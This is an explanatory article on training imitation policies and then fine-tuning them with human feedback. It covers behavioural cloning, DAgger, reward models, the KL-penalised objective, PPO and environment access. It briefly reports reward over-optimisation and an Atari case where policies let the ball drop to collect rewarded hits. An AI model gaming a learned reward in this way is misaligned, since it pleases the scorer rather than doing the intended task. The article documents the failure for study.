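# Fine-tuning imitation policies with human feedback, and the access to an environment it requires

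## Imitation policies and why they are corrected afterwards

Fine-tuning with human feedback trains a neural network to act in two stages. Developers first train the network to copy recorded human behaviour. They then let it act, collect people's judgements of what it did, and train it further on those judgements. OpenAI used the method in 2020 for models that summarise text and in 2022 for InstructGPT, a family of models that follow written instructions. DeepMind used it in 2022 for Sparrow, a dialogue system. The method then became standard for language models, and researchers have also applied it to simulated robots. Copying alone already produces much of the desired behaviour, and the second stage is meant to correct the particular ways in which it falls short.

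A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation, or state. The policy being trained here is a neural network. The environment is everything that determines what the policy observes after it acts, and a rollout is one run of the policy from a starting state to an end.

For a language model that summarises news articles, the state is the article plus the part of the summary written so far. The action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The environment only appends this token to the text, and the longer text is the new state. The rollout ends when the model produces a token that means "stop".

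*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2021) describes a policy trained to control a virtual robot in the Playhouse, a simulated set of rooms full of toys and furniture. The policy receives a small camera image and the words of a human player. It can move, look around, grab, push and speak. If the player asks for a book on the blue shelf and the robot turns left, the next image depends on where the walls are, what is lying on the floor and what the player has done in the meantime.

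### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to copy people is behavioural cloning. Developers collect a record of states s and the actions a that humans took in them, and adjust the network to make this loss as small as possible:

L(π) = − Σ log π(a | s)

The sum runs over the whole record, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded action. A step adds nothing to the loss if that probability is 1, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training therefore raises the probability of the human's actions in the situations where the human took them.

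When a language model is trained on a human-written answer with tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, the state at step i is the prompt plus the tokens before wᵢ, the action is wᵢ, and the loss is − Σ log π(wᵢ | prompt, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁). This is the same loss with tokens as actions, and practitioners call training with it supervised fine-tuning. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) explain the equivalence in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* and use it to apply results about robots to text.

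Cloning can produce capable policies. The Interactive Agents Team trained a policy on nearly three years of recorded play in the Playhouse, with one auxiliary objective added, and it interacted successfully with cooperative humans 75 per cent of the time. The team started with cloning partly because nobody could write a program that scores every possible request in the Playhouse, and people could not have graded a robot acting at random often enough to teach it anything.

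### What the loss leaves out

The loss at each step depends only on the probability the model gives to the recorded action. Suppose an article reports damage of three million pounds, and a model writing the summary splits its probability evenly between "million" and "billion". The loss on the recorded word, "million", is 0.69. The loss is also 0.69 when the model later splits its probability evenly between "big" and "large" where the human wrote "big". A reader would object only to "billion", but the record contains nothing that distinguishes the two errors. Letting the learner practise does not fix this by itself. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, observe that the earlier interactive methods "neither require nor benefit from information about the cost of actions".

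In the Playhouse, some design changes that improved the log-probabilities made the robot behave worse, and some badly overfitted models behaved better. The Interactive Agents Team therefore used scripted tasks and live trials with people to choose between models. The mismatch may arise because some errors matter more than others, though other faults of cloning could also produce it.

Cloning also copies poor demonstrations. Suppose the same situation appears ten times in the record, and people acted well seven times and carelessly three times. The loss is lowest when the policy acts well with probability 0.7 and carelessly with probability 0.3. More data of the same kind only brings the policy closer to that split. Imitation theory also allows for poor demonstrators. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows the "expert" to be any policy and bounds how far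 the learner falls short of it. Developers can delete the careless demonstrations, but somebody has to judge which ones those are.

### Compounding errors

The problem theorists have studied most is that cloning trains a policy on situations that humans brought about, but the policy then has to act in situations that it brought about itself. Competent drivers stay in lane, so recordings of their driving contain few images of a car with two wheels on the verge. When the cloned policy steers slightly wrong, the next image is slightly unfamiliar, which makes another steering error more likely. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) credits Pomerleau with first observing this cycle in 1989 and lists recent work on self-driving cars in which it reappeared.

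Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the cycle can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result in its usual form. Let a task last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's action, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

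cost(learner) ≤ cost(expert) + T²ε

With T = 20 and ε = 0.01, the chance that the learner leaves the expert's path is at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. Once off the path, it may reach states that the record doesn't cover, and in the worst case it incurs a cost of 1 at every step, up to 20 in total. The extra cost is therefore at most 0.2 × 20 = 4. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the bound would be 0.2.

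Four is an upper bound, but mistakes can grow quadratically with T. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen whose formula gives about 1.9 expected mistakes for the same T and ε. The example uses a string of two symbols, in which one slip makes every later symbol wrong until a second slip makes them right again. The bound is uninformative for long tasks, because once T is larger than 1/ε, T²ε exceeds T, which is the most mistakes any policy could make.

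Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation). It starts as cloning does, with a policy trained on the expert's own runs. That policy then acts, and the expert says what the right action would have been in each state it reached. These new pairs join the record, a fresh policy trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. The procedure keeps whichever policy does best on validation. Its guarantee is

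cost(learner) ≤ cost(expert) + uTε + a constant that does not grow with T

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small if the expert can get back on course within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if one mistake ruins the whole task. With T = 20 and ε = 0.01, the term that grows with T is 0.2 when u = 1, against 4 for cloning. When u = T, it is also 4. The comparison is a little too favorable to DAgger, because its ε is the error rate over the states that the learner's own policies reached, and 0.01 may be harder to achieve there than on the expert's states.

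Experiments confirmed this difference. In a racing game whose track floats in space, a policy cloned from a human player kept falling off. Adding more human laps did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained hardly any recoveries to copy. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each with about a thousand labelled images, the policy never fell off. In a version of *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert had always jumped from a good distance away and the training data had no examples of what to do right next to one.

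DAgger needs the expert because the learner can reach the bad state on its own, but the original demonstrations contain no action to imitate there. For *Mario*, the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly, so labels were easy to get. Labeling is harder for people. *HG-DAgger*, a paper on using the method with human experts, points out that the person's chosen action may never be carried out, so a driver who steers may get no response from the car and lose the feel that good driving depends on. Unlike cloning, DAgger therefore requires somewhere to run the learner and an expert who can name the right action wherever the learner ends up.

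### Do language models drift like robots?

Language models also face a mismatch between training and use, although a single wrong word seems less damaging than driving off a floating race track. A language model learns to predict each token from human text, but in use it predicts each token from its own output. Researchers call this exposure bias, and they disagree about how much harm it does.

Arora and colleagues measured how error accumulates in a small version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The model continued Wikipedia passages from 50 tokens up to 512, and a copy fine-tuned on Wikipedia stood in for the human author. Accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. The model made 61 per cent more error than it would have without accumulation when it always chose its most probable token, and 39 per cent more when it sampled from its probabilities. Both figures are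 far below the worst case, since at lengths of several hundred tokens the T² bound would allow hundreds of times the error expected without accumulation.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had looked for the same effect and found little. They gave a model trained on Wikipedia either a human-written opening or one it had generated itself, and compared the continuations. If exposure bias were serious, the model should have continued human openings better, and the advantage should have grown with the length of the opening. The gain on standard measures of text quality and diversity stayed within one per cent, and rose little or not at all as openings lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. The model returned to fairly good prose even after an opening of shuffled words, an ability He and colleagues call self-recovery. The two studies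 conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because He and colleagues used short openings and plain sampling, while Arora and colleagues followed the text for much longer and found the larger excess when the model did not sample.

Earlier analyses counted wrong actions. Foster and colleagues have since analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, and show that it can avoid the quadratic penalty for length if the network can represent the demonstrator's policy. For demonstrators who always act the same way in the same state, cloning then does as well as methods like DAgger can in general. The guarantee is weaker for text, because human writers do not always continue a sentence the same way, and for such demonstrators the quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are, roughly, recoverable.

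Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when a network cannot represent the demonstrator exactly, errors can grow with the length of the sequence. This can happen even when the network could have represented a good approximation, because next-token training may pick a worse one. They prove that every objective that adds up losses token by token has this weakness, including the objectives of interactive imitation methods. On this account, drift is a matter of degree in both robotics and language modelling. A robot policy that sees one camera image cannot fully represent a teacher who remembered the whole room, and a small language model cannot fully represent the internet text it is trained on.

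A newer experiment suggests that language models can also go wrong in a way the driving example does not capture. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum. Each turn named a word, and the model had to look up its number in a list in the prompt and add it to the total. They then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. A turn counted as correct if the addition was right, whatever total it started from, so carrying forward a wrong total did not in itself lower later scores. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of errors rose. Larger models were no better protected, but models that reason in writing before they answer were not affected. Sinha and colleagues suspect that next-token training is the cause, because a model that has learned to continue text in kind will continue an error-strewn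 transcript with more errors. If so, the model fails by imitating too faithfully, unlike the car, which had nothing to imitate. The experiment shows that past errors matter but does not isolate which part of training made them matter.

### Judging without demonstrating

Using DAgger for summaries would mean showing an annotator a half-written text that already contains a mistake and asking for the next word, then repeating this for every word that follows. Few people could do this well, and training on the answers would still count the false figure "billion" and the word "large" as equal mistakes. Reading two finished summaries and saying which is better is much easier. The reader can weigh the false figure as heavily as it deserves, and the policy can write the summaries itself, so that they contain the errors it tends to make.

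The reader also does not have to be able to write the better summary. In *Efficient Interactive Learning*, a thesis that treats robots and language models together, Swamy (2026) argues that learning from judgements is useful where checking an answer is easier than producing one. A passenger who cannot drive can tell which of two drives was smoother, and a patient can tell which of two explanations of a diagnosis made sense, though neither could have provided a demonstration.

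## How comparisons are turned into a new policy

Feedback fine-tuning further trains an imitation policy on human judgements of behaviour. Most developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fit a second network, the reward model, to annotators' choices so that it can score outputs nobody has read. Then they train the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists the same steps.

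RLHF does not have to start with an imitation policy. Researchers developed it on simple simulated robots and Atari games, and later applied it to language models that had already learned from text. The term "feedback fine-tuning" covers only cases that start with an imitation policy.

### Neighbouring methods

Inverse reinforcement learning also produces a reward function, but it does so by searching for the rewards that best explain an expert's demonstrations, and nobody judges what the learner does. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback* that demonstrations alone do not determine the exact boundary between permissible and impermissible actions.

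Li and colleagues train on demonstrations and preferences jointly. They look for one reward model that explains both, and require the policy to be the best one for that reward model. RLHF trains in stages and fits its reward model to preferences only. In their example of how this can go wrong, two actions are equally good and the demonstrators took each half the time. A mislabelled comparison gives one action a higher score, and the final policy favours it, despite the evidence in the demonstrations that the two were equal. In their experiments the joint method beat RLHF by large margins, especially when good preference data were scarce. More comparisons would also dilute the effect of the mislabelled one, so the example is a reason to avoid training in stages mainly when there are few comparisons.

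Developers can also act on human judgements before they have an imitation policy to correct, by changing pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from internet text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes one such attempt by Ngo and colleagues (2021), who wrote a list of trigger phrases and removed the documents that made a language model likely to produce them. Models trained on the remaining text wrote less harmful text but were slightly worse at predicting language. In feedback fine-tuning, annotators judge what a trained policy produces, whereas these researchers applied their judgement to documents that other people had written.

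Reinforcement learning on programmed rewards can use the same training algorithm as RLHF, and differs only in where the score comes from. Earlier work on summarising and translation used ROUGE and BLEU, programs that measure how much a text's wording overlaps with a human-written reference. Newer work uses programs that check whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Lambert treats this as a separate stage of training, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". People don't have to read the outputs, but the method only works for tasks where someone can write a program to score them, and no one has a program that recognises a good summary.

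### Collecting the comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors as annotators. Their three datasets show who has to supply what at each stage.

| Stage | Prompts | Outputs | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | About 13,000, from annotators and customers | Annotators write them | None |
| Reward model | About 33,000, from annotators and customers | Models write four to nine for each prompt | Annotators rank them |
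| Policy update | About 31,000, from customers only | The policy in training writes them | The reward model scores them |

Customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so annotators had to write the first ones. Ouyang and colleagues used these to train a model that attracted instructions from customers. Prompts were easier to find for the 2020 summarisation project. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries, which served as demonstrations.

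InstructGPT's imitation stage, the supervised fine-tuning described above, made 16 passes through the demonstrations. The loss on held-out demonstrations rose after the first pass, yet people preferred the outputs of models that had trained for longer. The imitation loss was therefore a poor guide to quality, as it had been in the Playhouse.

Next, the developers have the model answer a prompt several times. The answers differ because the model samples each token from its probabilities. Stiennon and colleagues also included other texts in their comparisons, such as the summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts and the outputs of baseline models. For InstructGPT, most of the compared outputs came from the imitation policies, and some from policies that had already been through the whole process once.

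Annotators compare outputs because they find it hard to grade them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early trials that people could not give consistent fine-grained marks, and their experiments on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as marks. The team showed annotators four outputs at a time, because most of the effort goes into reading the prompt. Ranking the outputs provides even more information for the same reading, since a ranking of K outputs yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 pairs for four outputs and 36 for nine.

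### The reward model

Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every output y for a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that people choose the higher-scoring output more often the further it is ahead:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

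If two summaries have scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the exponentials are 3.32 and 1.22, and people choose the first with probability 3.32 / 4.54 = 0.73. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same probability, since only the difference matters. Comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the scale. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries score 0 on average.

The reward model is usually a copy of the imitation policy with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. With y_w for the output that the annotator chose and y_l for the one they rejected, the loss is

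L(r) = − Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

In the example above, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the annotator chose the first summary and 1.31 if they chose the second. Suppose four annotators compare the same pair and three choose the first. The loss on those four judgements is lowest when the first summary's score is higher by log 3, or about 1.1. If all four choose the first, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, and only the limits of the network and its training stop it from widening further.

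Annotators don't state how bad a mistake is, so the reward model's score for a mistake depends on how consistently they reject it. The model can give a false figure a very low score because annotators consistently reject false figures, but it scores "big" and "large" about the same because annotators split almost evenly between them. A fault that everyone notices and mildly dislikes can therefore score as low as a serious one.

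Ouyang and colleagues used rankings, so each output appeared in several pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt at once. They also used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for a policy with 175 billion, partly because training a larger one could be unstable.

### The objective and its best policy

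The developers now have an imitation policy, π_ref, and a reward model that can score anything the policy writes. They look for a new policy π that maximises

J(π) = average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average runs over prompts and over the new policy's own outputs. The second term is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

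KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The penalty is zero when the new policy is identical to the imitation policy, and it grows as the new policy puts more probability on outputs that are unlikely under the imitation policy. The developers choose a number, β, that sets how strong the penalty is.

This objective has an exact solution. Fix one prompt, drop x from the notation, and write the objective as a single sum:

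J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Now define a policy π* by multiplying each imitation probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by a constant Z that makes the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, π_ref cancels out:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

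The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues stated this result in 2019. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give a full derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* and use the result to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

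For example, an imitation policy might have two possible outputs, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the reward model might score A at 0 and B at 1. With β = 1, the formula changes B's weight to 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 and leaves A's at 0.8, so B's new probability is 0.54 / 1.34 = 0.40. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is exp(2) = 7.39, and B's probability rises to 0.65. With β = 1, a policy that always wrote B would get the full reward of 1 minus a penalty of log 5 = 1.61, for a total of −0.61. The unchanged imitation policy gets 0.20, and the best policy, which writes B with probability 0.40, gets 0.30.

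The multiplier can also be calculated from annotators' preferences. A score difference of 1 means that annotators prefer B with probability 0.73, or odds of 2.72 to 1. With β = 1, fine-tuning multiplies the policy's odds of writing B by the odds that annotators prefer it, and with β = 0.5, by the square of those odds. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the whole formula as Bayesian updating, with the imitation policy as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and the new policy as the posterior.

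All of this treats a complete answer as one action. Ouyang and colleagues do the same in their set-up, where the environment presents a prompt, receives a response, returns a score, and ends the episode. Li and colleagues also give a version for tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot. The same formula then applies to each action, but r is replaced by the total reward the policy can expect from that action onwards, minus the penalties still to come. That quantity depends on how the environment will respond, so a reward model alone is not enough to calculate it.

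### What the penalty is for

Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, so a model asked for a story would write the same story every time. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward model. In practice, training on reward alone has made text more repetitive and less fluent in translation, summarising, dialogue and several other tasks. The first purpose of the penalty is to keep a spread of answers. Korbak and colleagues argue that this spread is useful even when a person wants only the best summary, because it gives a measure of the model's uncertainty and because a model's single most probable answer is often a poor one.

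The penalty for moving away from the imitation policy also keeps the new policy where the reward model can be trusted. The reward model has learned from a limited range of outputs, mostly ones that the imitation policy might write, so its scores for very different text are unreliable. A policy that moves far enough will produce text that scores well but reads badly, a failure known as over-optimisation. In Ziegler and colleagues' tasks of continuing a story in a given style, annotators judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

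A large β blocks improvements as well as nonsense. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) notes that some recent methods for checkable tasks drop the penalty to allow larger changes, while other work finds that a carefully designed penalty improves both reasoning and stability. Dropping the penalty is easier to justify where a program checks the answer, because the score stays reliable however unusual the text becomes, but the model may still lose variety.

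### Outputs the imitation policy never produces

The formula for π* multiplies each imitation probability by a positive number, so an output with zero imitation probability still has zero probability under π*, whatever its reward. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a short proof from the objective. Any policy that gives such an output positive probability incurs an infinite penalty, so it cannot be better than the imitation policy, which has no penalty.

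A language model rarely gives any text a probability of exactly zero, so fine-tuning can make almost any text more likely, but only up to a limit. If scores range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.5, the multiplier is at most 7.39, and an output that the imitation policy writes once in a thousand attempts cannot become more frequent than about once in 135. Lowering β raises this limit. But an output can be rewarded only if the policy produces it during training. Ziegler and colleagues used two million outputs in a training run, and a text with a starting probability of one in a trillion would almost certainly not be among them, unless earlier updates had made it more likely.

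The infinite penalty depends on which policy's outputs the divergence averages over. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) analyses a divergence that averages over the imitation policy's outputs instead, which gives new outputs only a finite penalty. This lets the new policy produce them but provides no information about whether they are good. With a fixed dataset and no assumption that links the rewards of different outputs, the best policy generally cannot be identified, so somebody still has to produce the new outputs and judge them.

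### How PPO updates the policy

Knowing the formula for π* is not enough to sample from it, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. Developers instead approach π* by trial and error, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017). One round of PPO for a language model goes as follows.

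1. The current policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch. Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 512 for summarising.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The KL penalty applies token by token: a token costs β times the logarithm of its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the imitation policy. These costs add up to the penalty for the whole answer.
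3. A further network, the value network, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The difference between what the answer went on to earn and what the network predicted is the token's advantage. It is positive if things went better than expected.
4. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, within a limit on how far one round can go.
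5. The value network learns from the rewards that arrived. The batch has then served its purpose, and the updated policy writes a new one.

The limit in the fourth step gives PPO its character. Let ρ be a token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

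where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the stated range with the nearest end of the range. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the token "million" had a probability of 0.30. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops growing once the probability reaches 0.36. If its advantage is negative, the objective stops growing once the probability has fallen to 0.24. One lucky answer therefore cannot change the policy very much.

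Clipping discourages the policy from moving far from its version in the previous round, but many small changes could still add up to a large one. The KL penalty therefore compares the policy with the imitation policy throughout training. Runs with the same β can still end at quite different distances from the imitation policy, so in some experiments Ziegler and colleagues chose a target distance and adjusted β by up to 2 per cent at a time to keep the policy at that distance.

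They also measured how close PPO gets to π*. For this test they replaced the annotators with a program that rated how positive a text sounded. The true reward was therefore known, and they could estimate the best achievable score by drawing many samples from the original model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million outputs, PPO still scored significantly below this estimate, but more training largely closed the gap. The formula therefore describes the policy that training approaches, and a policy that stops training early may fall well short of it.

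The procedure needs a lot of computing resources. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that PPO needs a reward model, a value network and a copy of the imitation policy alongside the policy in training, and each may be as large as the policy itself. PPO needs no new human judgements or labelled prompts, but it does need fresh rollouts in each round, because it learns from answers written by the latest policy. Developers can also send some of these answers back to annotators, refit the reward model and start again.

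### Best-of-n selection

A reward model can improve outputs without any change to the policy. In best-of-n selection, the imitation policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. In the two-output example, B appears at least once among two answers with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and among five with probability 0.67. Best-of-five selection thus gives B about the same share as a fully trained policy with β = 0.5.

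Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so B would win just as often if it scored 0.01 instead of 1. The KL-penalised objective also uses the size of the difference. With β = 0.5, a lead of 0.01 would raise B's odds by only 2 per cent. Both methods depend on what the imitation policy can already write. For example, best-of-n cannot pick an answer that never appears among the n.

PPO requires most of its computation during training, whereas best-of-n generates n answers every time someone uses the model. Developers can also combine selection with training by fine-tuning the policy on the selected answers, as if they were demonstrations, and then repeating the process. Xiong and colleagues note that Meta used this method for its language model Llama 2.

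Best-of-n also requires that trying an answer has no consequences. A language model can write five summaries, and four of them can be discarded unread. If a robot tried five ways of fetching a book, someone would have to reset the room after each attempt, or the attempts would have to be simulated.

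## What counts as access to an environment

How developers can use feedback depends partly on what they can do with the environment, and "having an environment" covers several quite different situations.

### The parts of an environment

Theorists usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) defines one by its states, its actions, the number of steps in a run, a distribution over starting states, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) and a reward R(s, a). The transition rule gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything relevant from the past.

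For feedback fine-tuning, it helps to list the other people and programs that respond to the policy as a separate part of the environment. Mathematically they belong to the transition rule, because their replies are part of what the policy observes next, but developers cannot copy a person the way they can copy a simulated room.

| Task | Starting situations | What happens next | Others who respond | Source of reward |
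|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | Articles | The chosen token joins the text | None | Annotators or a reward model |
| Pong | The opening serve | The game program moves the ball | The computer opponent | The score |
| Fetching a book in the Playhouse | Room layouts | The simulator computes the next image | The human player | Annotators or a reward model |

### From a fixed record to known rules

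Two teams with the same task may still have very different access to it.

| Access | What developers can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed record | Read what happened in past runs | Logs from human drivers |
| Rollouts from the start | Run the policy from a starting state to the end | A robot in a real kitchen |
| Resets | Return to a chosen state and continue from there | A video game with save files |
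| Known rules | Calculate the probability of every next state | Chess, or appending a token to a text |

Stronger access can always replace weaker access. Someone who knows the rules can write a program that returns to any state, someone who can return to any state can also start from the beginning, and anyone who can run a policy can record the runs. Resets also vary in strength. What theorists call a local simulator lets the learner return only to states it has already visited, while a generative model gives the outcome of any action in any state, including states the learner has never reached.

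A local simulator is often easy to build, because most simulators can save their state to memory, as *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) points out. Resetting to a saved state can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a robot reaches a locked cupboard in one run out of fifty and needs a hundred attempts at the lock. That takes about 5,000 runs without resets. With resets, it takes about fifty runs to reach the cupboard once, and then 99 short runs from the saved state.

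Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, proves that a learner with resets can find a good policy from a manageable number of samples if there is a limit on how widely the candidate policies can spread across the states of any environment. The same limit is not enough with rollouts alone, where every run has to begin at the start. Song, Bagnell and Singh (2024), in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning from Offline Observation Alone*, find a similar gap between resets and rollouts for a learner that has recordings of states without the actions taken in them. With resets, the learner can match the best policy that the recordings cover. The paper gives evidence that the problem is hard without resets unless the recordings could have come from one of the candidate policies.

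Stronger access does not guarantee success. Krishnamurthy and his co-authors prove that a learner that simply searches a class of policies can need an infeasible number of samples, even with a local simulator and a class that contains the best policy. Methods that estimate the value of states can succeed with the same access if they can represent the best policy's values. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that with the strongest access, finding the best policy is purely a computational problem, because the learner already knows the environment's rules. The computation can still be very hard, as it is in chess.

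### Behaviour and judgement

People who can judge whether behaviour is good are a separate resource from access to an environment, and different methods need different combinations of the two. Behavioural cloning needs only recorded expert behaviour. DAgger needs an environment and an expert who remains available. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) describes a class of imitation methods in between, which run the learner in the environment and compare its behaviour with recorded expert behaviour, so they don't need the expert after the recording. RLHF needs people while it collects comparisons and can then run PPO without them. Annotators can also judge recordings of a machine that no longer exists.

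In a simulator, behaviour is usually cheap and judgement is expensive. Researchers developed RLHF to deal with this imbalance.

### Learning from preferences in Atari games and simulated robots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies on eight simulated-robot tasks and seven Atari games without giving them the programmed reward. There was no imitation stage, and the policies began by acting at random. Three processes then ran side by side. The policy acted in the simulator and learned from a reward model's scores. A program chose pairs of clips from its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and contractors picked the better clip, called a tie or said they could not tell. The reward model kept refitting itself to their choices. It scored every step, and the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the sums:

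P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ( Σ r(steps of clip 1) − Σ r(steps of clip 2) )

Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results on Atari, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The policy learned to play most of the games, but never got past the first level of *Q\*bert* with human feedback. In the driving game *Enduro*, it did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score, because random driving rarely overtakes a car and contractors gave credit for progress towards doing so. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, which had no programmed reward, with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

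People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the policy's interactions with the environment. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so reducing the labour much further would have gained little.

The simulators supplied the starting states, the physics, the opponents and a new game whenever one ended. Christiano and colleagues hid other information that could have revealed the task to the policy. They covered the Atari score with a black rectangle and kept runs from ending when a robot fell over, since the policy could have learned from those endings that falling mattered. The researchers still had the true reward and used it to measure success and, in many experiments, to replace the contractors with a program that always chose the clip with the higher reward.

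Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added the imitation stage in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. A professional game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine games. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these episodes, ran it in the game, collected comparisons of clips of its play and fitted a reward model. They then ran 500 cycles, each with 100,000 steps of play, new comparisons and more reward-model training.

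A full run used 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps, which is more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps a second. Each comparison used two clips of 25 steps, so the comparisons covered at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7 per cent of the play. Most of the comparisons came from a program that read the true score, so the main results show what the method can do with a nearly ideal judge. Comparisons from human contractors worked about as well in most games but clearly worse in three. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the contractors rewarded hitting the ball more than scoring, and the policy sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart.

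Feedback improved on imitation in seven of the nine games according to the paper's summary, but in every game except *Private Eye* according to its detailed results. Imitation was also necessary in some games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where random play scores nothing, preferences alone led to no progress because the annotators had no good behaviour to prefer.

Outscoring the cloned policy is easier than outscoring the tester it copied. In *Pong*, the tester lost by an average of 8 points, and the final policy won by 19. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the tester averaged 33,220 points, and the final policy reached about 3,000. Training on the true score instead of a reward model reached only 4,640, so better judgements would have closed little of that gap.

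### Text as an environment with known rules

Language models give developers the strongest kind of access with almost no extra work. In the usual formulation, which *Hista and Numca* (2026) sets out, the chosen token is added to the text with probability 1, and the only reward comes when the text ends. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call these dynamics "deterministic, known, and tree-structured". They form a tree because texts that begin differently can never become the same text. To return to a state, developers feed the partial text back to the model. If a draft reads "The storm caused damage of three", they can have the model finish it a hundred times and count how often it continues with "billion".

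*RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that fine-tuning a language model with human feedback reduces to a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner sees a situation, takes one action, receives a reward and moves on to an unrelated situation. Because the state contains only the prompt and the policy's own tokens, the whole answer can be treated as a single action. This description fits a summary that receives one score at the end. It also implies that prompts and a source of reward are the only parts of the environment that developers still have to find.

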